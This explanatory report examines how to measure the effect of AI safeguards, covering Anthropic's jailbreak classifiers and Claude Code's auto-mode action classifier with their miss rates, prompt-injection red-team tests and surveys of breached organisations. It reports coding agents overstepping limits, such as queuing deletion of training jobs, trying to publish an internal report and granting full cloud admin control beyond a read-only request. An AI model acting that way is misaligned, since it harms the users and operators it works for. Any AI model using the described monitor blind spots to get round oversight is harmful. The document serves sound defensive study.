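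Attackers who are stopped at one target can move to another. Suppose two banks each suffer 10 thefts a year, one of them installs a monitor, and four of the thefts shift to the other bank. Comparing the banks, which now have 6 and 14 thefts, suggests that the monitor prevents 8 thefts a year, when it protected one bank from 4 and prevented none overall. This problem affects studies of detection more than studies of rules that apply to every bank, because an attacker who fails at a monitored bank can immediately try an unmonitored one, while a universal rule leaves fewer other banks to attack. It affects studies of accidents less, because an AI agent's own mistakes don't shift to other targets in this way.

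Changes in AI models are a bigger problem for governance studies than for detector trials, because governance takes longer to work. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete without help doubles roughly every four months. If a company takes a year to set up an audit programme and researchers then observe it for another year, that length doubles six times, so agents at the end can handle tasks 64 times as long as at the start. That change alone could make incidents rise or fall. A detector trial can finish within days, using the same model throughout. Its result may become outdated just as quickly, but it is valid for the model tested.

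Inconsistent definitions, such as whether a blocked attack counts as an incident, are also a bigger problem for governance studies than for detection studies. Governance studies usually compare companies or countries, which may define incidents differently. A detection study normally applies one definition to all its events, so the problem arises only when somebody compares different studies.

### How large a study has to be

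Serious incidents are rare enough that a record without any may mean very little. If each of n independent sessions has a probability p of an incident, the probability of no incidents is (1 − p)ⁿ. When researchers observe no incidents in n sessions, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 0.05, which is about 3/n for large n.

For example, a company whose monitored agent has run 1,000 sessions without an incident can rule out rates above about 3 in 1,000. If the rate without a monitor is 1 in 1,000, an unmonitored agent would have a 37% chance of the same clean record, so the record is weak evidence that the monitor works. The company would need about 3,000 clean sessions to show that the monitored rate is below 1 in 1,000.

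For catastrophes, the record needed to confirm a low risk is impractically long. Trout and colleagues recount that nuclear insurers estimated the frequency of serious accidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, while a government report from the same period put it at one in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude. Confirming the government's figure solely from a record free of serious accidents would have taken 60,000 reactor-years, or 600 years with 100 reactors.

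Comparing organisations with and without a safeguard takes more data still. A standard formula for the number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of organisations without the safeguard that have an incident in a year, and p₂ is the same share for organisations with it. The 1.96 sets the risk of finding a difference where none exists at 5%. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, so it would detect a real fall from p₁ to p₂ four times out of five.

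| Fall in the yearly rate | Organisations per group | Expected number with an incident in the group without the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | about 200 | 40 |
| 8% to 4% | about 550 | 44 |
| 2% to 1% | about 2,300 | 46 |
| 2% to 1.5% | about 10,800 | 216 |
| 0.2% to 0.1% | about 23,500 | 47 |

A study needs roughly 40 to 50 affected organisations in the unprotected group to detect a halving of the incident rate, whatever that rate is. If incidents are ten times rarer, the study must include about ten times as many organisations to reach that number. Smaller effects are much harder to detect, and a study of a safeguard that prevents a quarter of incidents instead of half needs nearly five times as many organisations.

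The 8% in the table is the share of organisations that reported an AI incident in Stanford HAI's survey, so a study of AI incidents in general might be feasible with about 1,100 organisations. Serious security breaches are presumably less common, so a study of them would need more organisations.

These figures assume that organisations notice every incident. If they notice only 30%, rates of 2% and 1% appear as 0.6% and 0.3%, and the study needs about 7,800 organisations per group instead of 2,300. The formula also assumes that incidents are independent. This is doubtful because, according to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the underlying models for over 80% of deployments. If one flaw in a model causes incidents at 50 customers in the same week, those incidents provide little more information than a single incident would.

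Detection studies can measure a fall in incidents more easily than governance studies because they can compare sessions instead of organisations. Detecting a fall from 1 incident in 1,000 sessions to 1 in 2,000 takes about 47,000 sessions per group. A single large company could supply that many sessions, but it would be only one data point in a governance study.

### Designs that could work

Randomisation addresses more of these problems than any other method. A company could randomly choose which agent sessions run with a monitor, or a regulator could randomly choose which volunteers join an audit programme. The groups would then tend to be similar in carefulness, past breaches and other traits, including ones nobody thought to measure. For this, researchers need control over who gets the safeguard, a large sample, and a way to count incidents that doesn't depend on the safeguard. For example,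 investigators could count incidents in a random sample of logs from both groups without knowing which group each log came from.

The main weakness of a randomised trial is that the groups can affect each other. An attacker blocked by the monitor can keep trying until an attempt reaches an unmonitored session. This adds incidents to the comparison group and exaggerates the benefit of monitoring. Randomising whole companies reduces the problem, but the study may then need thousands of companies.

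Some organisations will refuse to leave anyone unprotected for the whole study. They can use a staggered rollout, in which everyone eventually gets the safeguard, but in random order. A chain of 60 hospitals might introduce approval rules for AI agents at 10 hospitals each quarter, and compare the hospitals that have the rules with those still waiting. A new model that reaches every hospital at once should not bias this comparison much, since both groups get it. Head office has to keep to the random order, even if it would prefer to start with the riskiest hospitals. The main weakness is that the comparison group shrinks every quarter until no hospitals are left in it, which makes it hard to measure the effect of safeguards that take years to work, such as audits.

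Detectors can also run in a log-only mode, recording what they would have blocked but letting everything through. Researchers can then compare the flags with the incidents that occurred to measure recall and false positives on real traffic. They need complete logs and an independent way of finding harmful events, because the events the detector missed matter most. The main weakness is that nobody reacts to a silent detector. Attackers don't look for ways around it and staff don't get tired of its alarms, so the results predict how it will perform when blocking begins better than how it will perform months later. The company also has to intervene when the detector flags a theft in progress, so the most serious cases drop out of the test.

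Researchers who plant test events know how many there were, so they can measure the share that is detected without knowing how many real harmful events occurred. A security team might slip 50 harmless imitation attacks into a year of ordinary traffic, without warning the staff on call, and count how many set off an alarm and how many lead somebody to stop the agent. This tests governance as well as detection. The team can also use the results to correct the incident count. If the company in the earlier example notices 40 of 50 planted events, it can estimate that it notices 80% of real incidents, and that its 4.8 recorded incidents correspond to 6 actual ones. With only 50 tests, the 80% is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way, so the corrected figure could be anywhere from about 5.3 to 7, before allowing for chance in the count itself.

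Planted events have to be realistic as well as harmless, and realism is the method's weakest point. Real attackers think of things the security team did not, and both staff and AI models may recognise a drill.

To estimate a law's effect, researchers usually have to settle for comparing how incident rates changed after it took effect. They subtract the change among similar companies the law doesn't cover from the change among companies it does. This requires a clear start date, a comparable group outside the law, and consistent reporting in both groups. Recent AI laws meet few of these conditions so far. California's SB 53 applies to only a handful of developers, and the EU has delayed some of its AI law's obligations.

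The main weakness of comparing companies covered by a law with companies outside it is that the law often changes reporting as well as behaviour. Suppose a law reduces incidents from 10 to 7 per 1,000 companies, while incidents at companies outside it fall from 10 to 9. The law has prevented 2 incidents per 1,000 companies. But suppose it also raises the share of incidents that companies report from 30% to 60%, while the share elsewhere stays at 30%. Recorded incidents then rise from 3 to 4.2 under the law and fall from 3 to 2.7 elsewhere, so the law appears to have caused 1.5 incidents per 1,000 companies.

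Changes in reporting can also make a policy look more effective than it is. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) describes a policy change in North Dakota that caused a sharp drop in reported collisions with animals. Anyone who relied on the records might have thought the roads had become much safer.

Insurance claims are a promising source for governance in particular. An insurer has to pay for a loss, so it has good reason to check that the loss happened, and it can also check which controls the customer really had. Researchers would need many policies, controls that the insurer has tested instead of merely asking about them, and claims that identify AI as the cause. At present, Trout and colleagues write, most of the risk from AI agents sits in ordinary policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. (Their lead author works for a company that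 underwrites AI risks, and so has an interest in this market growing.)

Anaesthesia has been cited as a precedent. In the US, insurers and anaesthetists began pooling malpractice claims to find out what was going wrong, and insurers gave discounts of 15–25% to those who adopted the resulting practices. Deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. The project probably deserves part of the credit, but there was no control group, and much else in medicine improved over those two decades.

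The main weakness of insurance data is that the customers are not a random sample. Careful companies may find the premium too high for them and stay out, while riskier ones sign up. Claims also take time to accumulate, and by then customers may be using quite different AI systems.

Replaying the logs of past incidents to test a safeguard, as OpenAI has done with some of its own incidents, takes few resources and puts nobody at risk. The logs must include everything the safeguard would have seen at the time, and its designers must not have already adjusted it to catch the incident being replayed. The safeguard should also be run on logs from uneventful days, because incident logs alone can't be used to measure false alarms.

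The main weakness of replay is that the log cannot show what would have happened after the safeguard acted. If a monitor had blocked the coding agent's first attempt to send out the customer records, the agent might have given up or found another route, but the log contains only what the agent did without being blocked. Replaying governance is even harder, because a log can show that an alarm would have gone off at 2 a.m. but not whether the person on call would have stopped the system.

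## How well do runtime detectors work?

Testing a detector with deliberate attacks takes less guesswork than replaying an old incident, because the testers know which events were harmful. Anthropic has published detailed tests of this kind for its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard its Claude models against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

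### How developers build a detector

The process described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) starts with a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content Claude may and may not produce. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

Claude then uses the rules to write many prompts and answers for each kind of content. Anthropic translates some into other languages and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, so the training examples cover more than the attacks people have already tried. It also adds harmless questions from a contractor to make the classifier less likely to refuse ordinary requests.

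Anthropic uses these examples to train a language model to score text for harmfulness, and the system blocks text that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also refuses more harmless users. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the threshold for many of their tests so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the real chats in a public collection.

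Running a separate language model on every conversation takes a lot of compute, so the newer version starts with a screen that needs much less. While Claude writes, it computes many internal numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). A *linear probe* multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up to get a score. Claude has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The system averages the probe's score over recent tokens so that one odd word won't stop a harmless answer.

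If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a stronger classifier, which Anthropic built from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. This classifier checks the question and answer together, because an answer that looks harmless alone may be harmful as a reply to a particular question. The system then combines the two scores (weighted 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier) and stops the answer if the result is too high. A false alarm from the probe therefore uses some computing time but doesn't by itself cause a refusal. In a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier.

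The probe and the stronger classifier also tend to make different mistakes. On past jailbreak attempts, their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and combining them stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

### From the first version to the second

The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from February 2025, used separate classifiers for the user's input and Claude's output. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Compute costs rose by 23.7%. Refusals of real users' queries rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, which is too few to rule out chance.

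An attack success rate per prompt can make a system look safer than it is, because attackers can try more than once. If every prompt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, an attacker who sent 16 prompts would have about an even chance of at least one succeeding. Real attempts aren't independent, so Anthropic also looked for *universal* jailbreaks, single methods that work on a whole set of forbidden questions.

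In a two-month contest, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an Anthropic prototype, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical. Anthropic then opened a more practical version to the public for a week. Four participants got past all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Participants in the public test could see whether each answer was detailed enough to count, which made their task easier than a real attacker's.

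The January 2026 paper compares four designs. In the table, a "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as the answer from a model without safeguards, as measured by a scoring rubric.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused | Compute cost relative to the first design |
|---|---|---|---|
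| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Two stages, with a probe as the first | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Anthropic presents the last design as ready for production. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. It needs about one-fortieth of the computing used by the exchange classifier in the second row and, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, roughly 1% of the computing used to run the model.

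The evidence that the probe design saves compute is stronger than the evidence that it is more robust. If it were as vulnerable as the two-stage design without a probe, testers would find an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about half the time. Even if it were as vulnerable as the oldest design, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. Attempts by the same person are also not independent, which weakens the evidence further. Experts outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design without a probe, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

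Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured a version of the older design themselves, it refused 0.073% of real traffic, which would make the drop about a third.

The 0.05% is the share of all queries the system would have refused during a log-only shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. This is close to the false positive rate if harmful queries are rare. Nobody measured the system's recall on real traffic. The tests also don't show whether the classifiers kept anyone from building a weapon, or how a similar design would handle prompt injection or an agent's own mistakes.

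### False alarms when harm is rare

A false positive rate of 0.05% sounds negligible, but harmful requests may be much rarer than one in 2,000. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out the consequences for ordinary computer security in 2000. If b is the share of events that are harmful, r is recall and f is the false positive rate, then:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

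Suppose users have 1,000,000 exchanges with a chatbot, 10 of which are harmful, and a detector has 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.05%. On average, it flags 9.5 harmful exchanges and about 500 harmless ones, so its precision is about 2%. At a false positive rate of 0.38%, it flags about 3,800 harmless exchanges, and its precision falls to about 0.25%.

These inputs are illustrative. The false positive rates are close to Anthropic's published refusal figures, but the 95% comes from automated tests of the first version, and the figure of 10 harmful exchanges is invented. If 1,000 of the million exchanges were harmful, rather than 10, precision at the lower false positive rate would be about 66%.

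Better recall would hardly improve precision. With only 10 harmful exchanges, a detector that caught all of them would still have a precision of about 2%. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 for half of the detector's alarms to be true.

Axelsson's example is a small computer network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and has two intrusions a day, each affecting 10 records. Even a system that detects every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected security staff to learn to ignore a system with many false alarms, even if they had time to investigate every one. He found no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested that most operators would lose faith in an alarm by the time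 half of its warnings were false.

If the system in the chatbot example blocks automatically, 500 people get an unhelpful answer. If an analyst instead spends 10 minutes investigating each flag, the false alarms take more than 80 hours.

A second stage helps because harmful exchanges are more common among those the first stage passes on. If the first stage passes on 5.5% of the million exchanges, including all 10 harmful ones, the harmful share rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5,500. Anthropic suggests that analysts also look for users who set off the classifier repeatedly. This works less well if many false alarms come from the same users, such as a toxicologist whose legitimate questions may set off the classifier every day.

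### Reviewing what coding agents do

A detector for a coding agent has to determine whether the user authorised an action, as well as whether the action is dangerous. Deleting a folder may be what one user wants but cause another to lose important files.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked the user to approve each command. In 2026 Anthropic introduced "auto mode", in which a classifier makes most of these decisions, and in August it began making auto mode the default on several plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. For riskier actions, such as most shell commands, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision.

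The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. It missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. The second stage reasons about whatever the first one flagged, which cut false positives to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents. But the second stage also let through some dangerous actions that the first had flagged, which raised the miss rate to 17%. The agent receives the reason its action was blocked and usually tries a safer route.

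Miss rates for auto mode vary enormously between tests. The figures below come from that article, a later post, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and a summary of a stress test, BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

| What the detector had to catch | Number of harmful actions | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
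| Synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, after Anthropic improved the classifier | not given | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands in a study of human reviewers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% |
| Actions outside deliberately ambiguous permissions | 142 | 81% |

Anthropic changed the classifier during 2026, so the rows don't all describe the same version. But most of the difference probably comes from the tests, because obvious data theft is easier to recognise than an agent deleting the wrong one of two similar folders.

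The 17% figure is the closest to a miss rate in real use, and Anthropic calls it "the honest number". It is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The classifier might also be more likely to miss those.

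The 81% figure comes from a benchmark that places permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so it is not an estimate for ordinary use. The detector also blocked 19.8% of the permitted actions. Some actions never reached the classifier, but it missed 70.3% of the forbidden actions it did review.

Other companies' products also miss many out-of-scope actions when permissions are vague. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that on another deliberately ambiguous benchmark, OpenAI's Codex missed 77 of 83 such actions and Qwen Code missed 26 of 33. When the researchers added a statement of what the user had authorised, every model they tested missed fewer. The statements came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always complete and correct, unlike most real instructions.

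When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions its classifier had missed, it found that in most cases the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A better classifier may help, but so would a clear governance decision about what the agent may do.

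### Judging effects instead of text

The text of a command also may not show what the command will do. A command to clean up a project might delete temporary files in one folder and the source code in another, depending on the instructions stored there. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called Caper that first runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace. It records which files changed and whether the command tried to use the network. A language model then compares these effects with the user's request. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state.

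Wu and colleagues compared Caper with other approval systems on 682 tasks in which careless work causes harm, such as leaking a password. Without an approval system, 19.7% of tasks ended in harm. Five systems that judge the text of commands reduced this to between 14.8% and 18.8%, and Caper reduced it to 6.7%.

Claude Code's auto mode did best of the five, with harm at 14.8%. This result is hard to compare with Anthropic's study, in which auto mode caught 89% of dangerous commands, because Wu and colleagues used an OpenAI model as the classifier and a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent. Replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper while keeping both models the same reduced harm to 10.0%, which is better evidence that observing effects helps.

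Wu and colleagues also built 102 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same request and command, but the program that the command runs is harmful in only one of them. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and a harmless one in 1.0% of the safe tasks. Without the report on effects, the same model blocked a harmless command in 61.8% of the safe tasks. Wu and colleagues also developed Caper, and their benchmark tests exactly the situation it was made for.

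Approval systems also prevent some useful work. On the 682 tasks, the agent completed 57.4% safely with no approval system, 48.6% with Caper and 44.0% with auto mode. Caper depends on a structural limit as well as on detection, because it can't undo anything that leaves the sealed copy. Until it has made a decision, it has to keep commands off the network or restrict what they can reach.

### Detectors compared with human reviewers

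A company that doesn't use automatic review may have to rely on people to approve each command. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Testers who had seen at least 50 requests refused about 5%.

The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing to lose, so developers might be more careful with their own code. Still, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, but the high rate suggests that many users don't read them closely. The experiment suggests that a detector can outperform human approval when people review a long series of routine requests. It doesn't show how well reviewers would do if they saw only a few important ones. Anthropic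 still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures are closer to an incident rate than a benchmark score is, but users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm.

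Looking only at flagged sessions can also distort the comparison, because the safety system may flag one mode more often than the other. Suppose 1,000 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions each include six with serious harm. If the system flags 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, then 6% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions involve serious harm, even though it is equally common in both modes. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to publish how many sessions of each kind there were and how many were flagged.

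### Instructions planted in web pages and files

Claude Code also has a probe that scans web pages, files and other material for prompt injections. When the probe finds a likely injection, it adds a warning before the agent receives the text. If the warning fails, the action classifier may still stop the attack.

Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test these defences in July 2026. The firm ran 72 attack scenarios 10 times each against several models. None of the runs succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with automatic review.

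The detectors may account for little of Claude's score. Attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average with auto mode's safeguards switched off, so the detectors had almost nothing to stop. A detector's effect is easier to see in Codex, where automatic review cut the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%, or by about two thirds.

The 720 attempts also provide less evidence than 720 independent ones would, because they cover only 72 scenarios, and repeated runs of one scenario are likely to end the same way. If each scenario counts only once, the rule from the previous section gives an upper bound of about 4%, instead of 0.4%, for the attacks' success rate against auto mode. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, and it used its own browser connection, which lacked the safeguards in the two companies' browser extensions. OpenAI updated its automatic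 review soon after the test.

### Detecting an incident and repairing the damage

A detector can still limit the damage from a harmful action if it detects the action quickly enough. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, February 2026) describes a system that checks after each relevant step an agent takes whether an incident has occurred. For example, a rule might prohibit copying a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If the agent does so, AIR has it delete the copy, check for other exposed files and stop the task. The agent then writes a new rule to block similar plans.

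Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on agents that write code, agents that browse the web and agents that act in a simulated home. Across the three sets of tests, AIR detected 729 of the 757 incidents the agents caused, or 96%. Containment and recovery, where possible, worked more than 90% of the time, as did the new preventive rules.

This may overstate how well AIR would handle unfamiliar incidents. Xiao and colleagues wrote its rules by hand from the benchmarks' own descriptions of the risks, so the rules covered the kinds of incident the benchmarks contained. When a language model wrote the rules instead, detection fell to about 85% for coding agents and 89% for browser agents, and was 96% in the simulated home.

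AIR raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, but a sample this small can't rule out a rate as high as 3.5%, which is many times the rates Anthropic reports. None of the 85 were coding tasks, and the agent failed to complete 27 of the 35 browser tasks for unrelated reasons.

Detection after the fact also has limits that better rules can't remove. AIR can delete a file copied to the wrong place, but it can't recall a document that an agent has posted online. A check took about 7 to 12 seconds on average, and repairs took another 11 to 26 seconds. Safe tasks took 40% to 44% longer with AIR running. AIR mainly shortens a first incident and limits its damage, and it makes incidents less frequent by preventing similar ones later.

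Detectors generally do worse against attackers who adapt to them than against a fixed set of test attacks. Newer models are also becoming harder to monitor, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute's report on its tests of models before release.

### Blocked attempts and prevented incidents

Developers can easily count the attempts a detector blocks, but this count may be much higher than the number of incidents it prevents. Suppose the monitor at the company with the coding agent blocks 1,000 actions in a year. Of these, 600 are harmless and 250 are tests by the security team. The other 150 come from only 30 sessions, because the agents keep retrying. In 20 of those sessions, the action would have done no damage, perhaps because the company had a backup of the deleted file. The monitor has therefore prevented 10 incidents,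 or one for every 100 blocks. These numbers are invented, but a company could estimate its own by having people investigate a random sample of blocks.

Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a blocked action, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But false alarms alone could produce that figure. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block.

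Descriptions of individual blocks can be more informative, and Anthropic gives three from its own staff's use of Claude Code. In one, the agent tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of AI chips. Blocking that almost certainly prevented an incident. In another, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The harm would have depended on what the report contained. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to grant full administrative control of the cloud account. That permission would have been dangerous, but it would have caused damage only if somebody had later misused it.

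For chatbots, the harm from an answer is even harder to judge. In Anthropic's 2025 demo, 339 experienced participants held more than 300,000 chats and tried to get forbidden answers as part of a contest. Even when someone really wants to build a weapon, a refusal may not prevent an incident, because they may lack the skill or materials to use the answer or may find the same information elsewhere.

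## Do organisations with more governance or monitoring report fewer incidents?

Tests of detectors count attacks and blocked actions, so they can't show whether a company that buys a detector or writes an AI policy goes on to have fewer incidents. Most published figures on this question come from surveys, usually paid for by companies that sell security products, and their results conflict. In one survey, organisations that limited what their AI could access were less than a quarter as likely to report an incident as those that didn't. In another, organisations with AI security controls seem to have reported incidents more often than those without. The best-known study covers only organisations that had a breach.

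### IBM's study of breached organisations

That study is IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026*. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, held 3,558 interviews about breaches at 602 organisations in 16 countries and regions. The breaches happened between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM sponsored the research and analysed the results, and as ComplexDiscovery points out, it also sells the kinds of identity, encryption and automation products that the findings favour.

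Of the 602 organisations, 68% had no finished policy for governing AI: 35% had no policy at all and 33% were still writing one. Compared with a year earlier, the share with no policy had fallen from 41% and the share writing one had risen from 22%, while the share with a finished policy had fallen from 37% to 32%.

Five of the six governance controls that Ponemon measured in both years became less common:

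| Control | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict approval process for deploying AI | 45% | 38% |
| AI governance technology | 39% | 33% |
| Governance framework | 39% | 33% |
| Staff training on AI risks | 36% | 30% |
| Regular audits for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% |
| Adversarial testing | 22% | 25% |

Over the same period, the share of organisations reporting a security incident that involved an AI model or application rose from 13% to 21%. The share with an incident involving AI tools that staff used without approval rose from 20% to 43%. Weaker controls may not explain these increases. Ponemon draws a new sample each year, so the figures don't show that any company dropped a control, and companies were also using much more AI in the second year.

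Ponemon acknowledges other limits. It chose organisations by judgement instead of at random, so margins of error don't apply, and it believes its selection favours those with mature security programmes. It didn't test whether organisations that declined to take part were different. It extrapolated costs instead of taking them from financial records, and organisations described their own controls. The 68% may be too low for breached organisations in general, since those with mature programmes are more likely to have a policy, but nobody can determine the size or even the direction of the bias from this design.

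### What a sample of victims can show

The study's most quoted finding on AI security is that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* put the figure at 97%. Without a comparison group of organisations that had no such breach, it is unclear whether these controls reduce incidents.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 companies have an AI-related breach. Of those 100, 92 lacked access controls and 8 had them. The table shows what this would mean under three assumptions about the other 900.

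| Share of the other 900 that lacked controls | Breach rate without controls | Breach rate with controls |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 92 of 920 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| 50% | 92 of 542 (17%) | 8 of 458 (1.7%) |
| 97% | 92 of 965 (9.5%) | 8 of 35 (23%) |

The 92% figure is the same in all three cases. In the first, access controls make no difference. In the second, companies without them are about ten times as likely to have a breach. In the third, companies with them are more likely to have one.

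IBM has no data on companies without a breach, but its figures allow a rough comparison within the sample. IBM reports that 40% of the 602 organisations, or about 241, used access controls on AI models and data. About 126 organisations had an AI-related breach, and if 92% of those lacked controls, only about 10 had them. The other 231 or so organisations with controls must be among the 476 whose breach didn't involve AI, so about 51% of those 476 lacked controls, which is close to the second row of the table. On these figures, about 32% of the organisations without controls had an AI-related breach, compared with about 4% of those with them.

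This is a much better argument for access controls than the 92% alone, but it has a serious weakness because the two percentages may measure different things. In 2025, IBM described the 97% as a share of breaches in which the AI systems involved lacked proper controls. A company that protects nine of its ten models and has a breach through the tenth could count as lacking controls in one figure and as having them in the other. People are also less likely to call a control "proper" once someone has got past it. If many of the 116 victims without "proper" controls did have some, the gap would shrink or disappear.

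Studying only companies that had a breach can also hide a real benefit. Suppose 1,000 companies have a strict approval process for new software and 1,000 don't, and the process halves the number of breaches of every kind. Fifty companies in the first group and 100 in the second have a breach. If a fifth of breaches involve AI, the first group has 10 AI-related breaches and the second has 20. But a researcher who interviews only the breached companies will find that AI was involved in 20% of breaches in both groups, and may conclude that the approval process makes no difference.

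The causes that victims reported are another reason to be cautious about crediting AI policies or AI monitors with fewer incidents. In IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), the most common causes of breaches targeting AI were compromised applications, plug-ins and programming interfaces (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). A company can fix these with ordinary security work, whether or not it has an AI policy or a classifier that reads prompts.

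### Cheaper and shorter breaches

IBM's figures on detection concern the cost and duration of breaches. Organisations that made extensive use of AI and automation in their security work, 36% of the sample, averaged $4 million per breach and took 215 days to resolve it. Those that used none, about a quarter of the sample, averaged $5.93 million and 280 days. IBM credits AI and automation with "delivering an average savings of USD 1.93 million per breach".

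These tools defend a company rather than monitor its AI. For example, half of the organisations had AI agents that hunted for threats or helped respond to and contain them. The breaches were also mostly conventional. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about monitors that watch coding agents, although it fits the argument that automation helps defenders act faster.

The study also doesn't show that automation caused the savings because, as ComplexDiscovery notes, it doesn't control for the maturity of a company's security programme.

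Better detection could lower the average cost without making any breach cheaper. Suppose every company has two breaches, one costing $6 million and the other $2 million. Companies without automation notice only the larger one, so their average is $6 million, while companies with automation notice both and average $4 million. The averages differ by $2 million, although every company lost the same amount. It is unknown how much of IBM's $1.93 million difference arises this way.

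The $1.93 million saving associated with extensive use of automation can't be compared directly with the $225,622 associated with identity and access management, because the two figures use different baselines. The first is the gap between extensive users and non-users, while the second is measured against the average breach. The ratio between them therefore doesn't show that detection is more than eight times as valuable as controlling access. Extensive users' breaches cost about $1 million less than the average of $4.99 million, so about half of the $1.93 million comes from the choice of baseline. The remaining difference is still an association, and IBM measured each of its 30 cost factors in isolation, so the savings can't be added together.

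None of this concerns how often breaches happen. A company with two $4 million breaches a year loses more than a company with one $5.93 million breach.

### The claim that governance cuts incidents by 45%

A claim that organisations with structured AI oversight have 45% fewer incidents has circulated widely in 2026. The newsletter Shadow AI Watch (2026) wrote that the figure "quantifies what governance advocates have argued for years".

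The newsletter took the 45% figure from Kumar (2026), in *AI Security Statistics 2026*, a compilation published by Practical DevSecOps, a company that sells security training. Kumar credits the consultancy McKinsey's *State of AI* report, but gives no year, sample, definition of an incident or method. It isn't clear whether the figure compares the number of incidents or the share of companies that had one, or what counted as "mature" governance.

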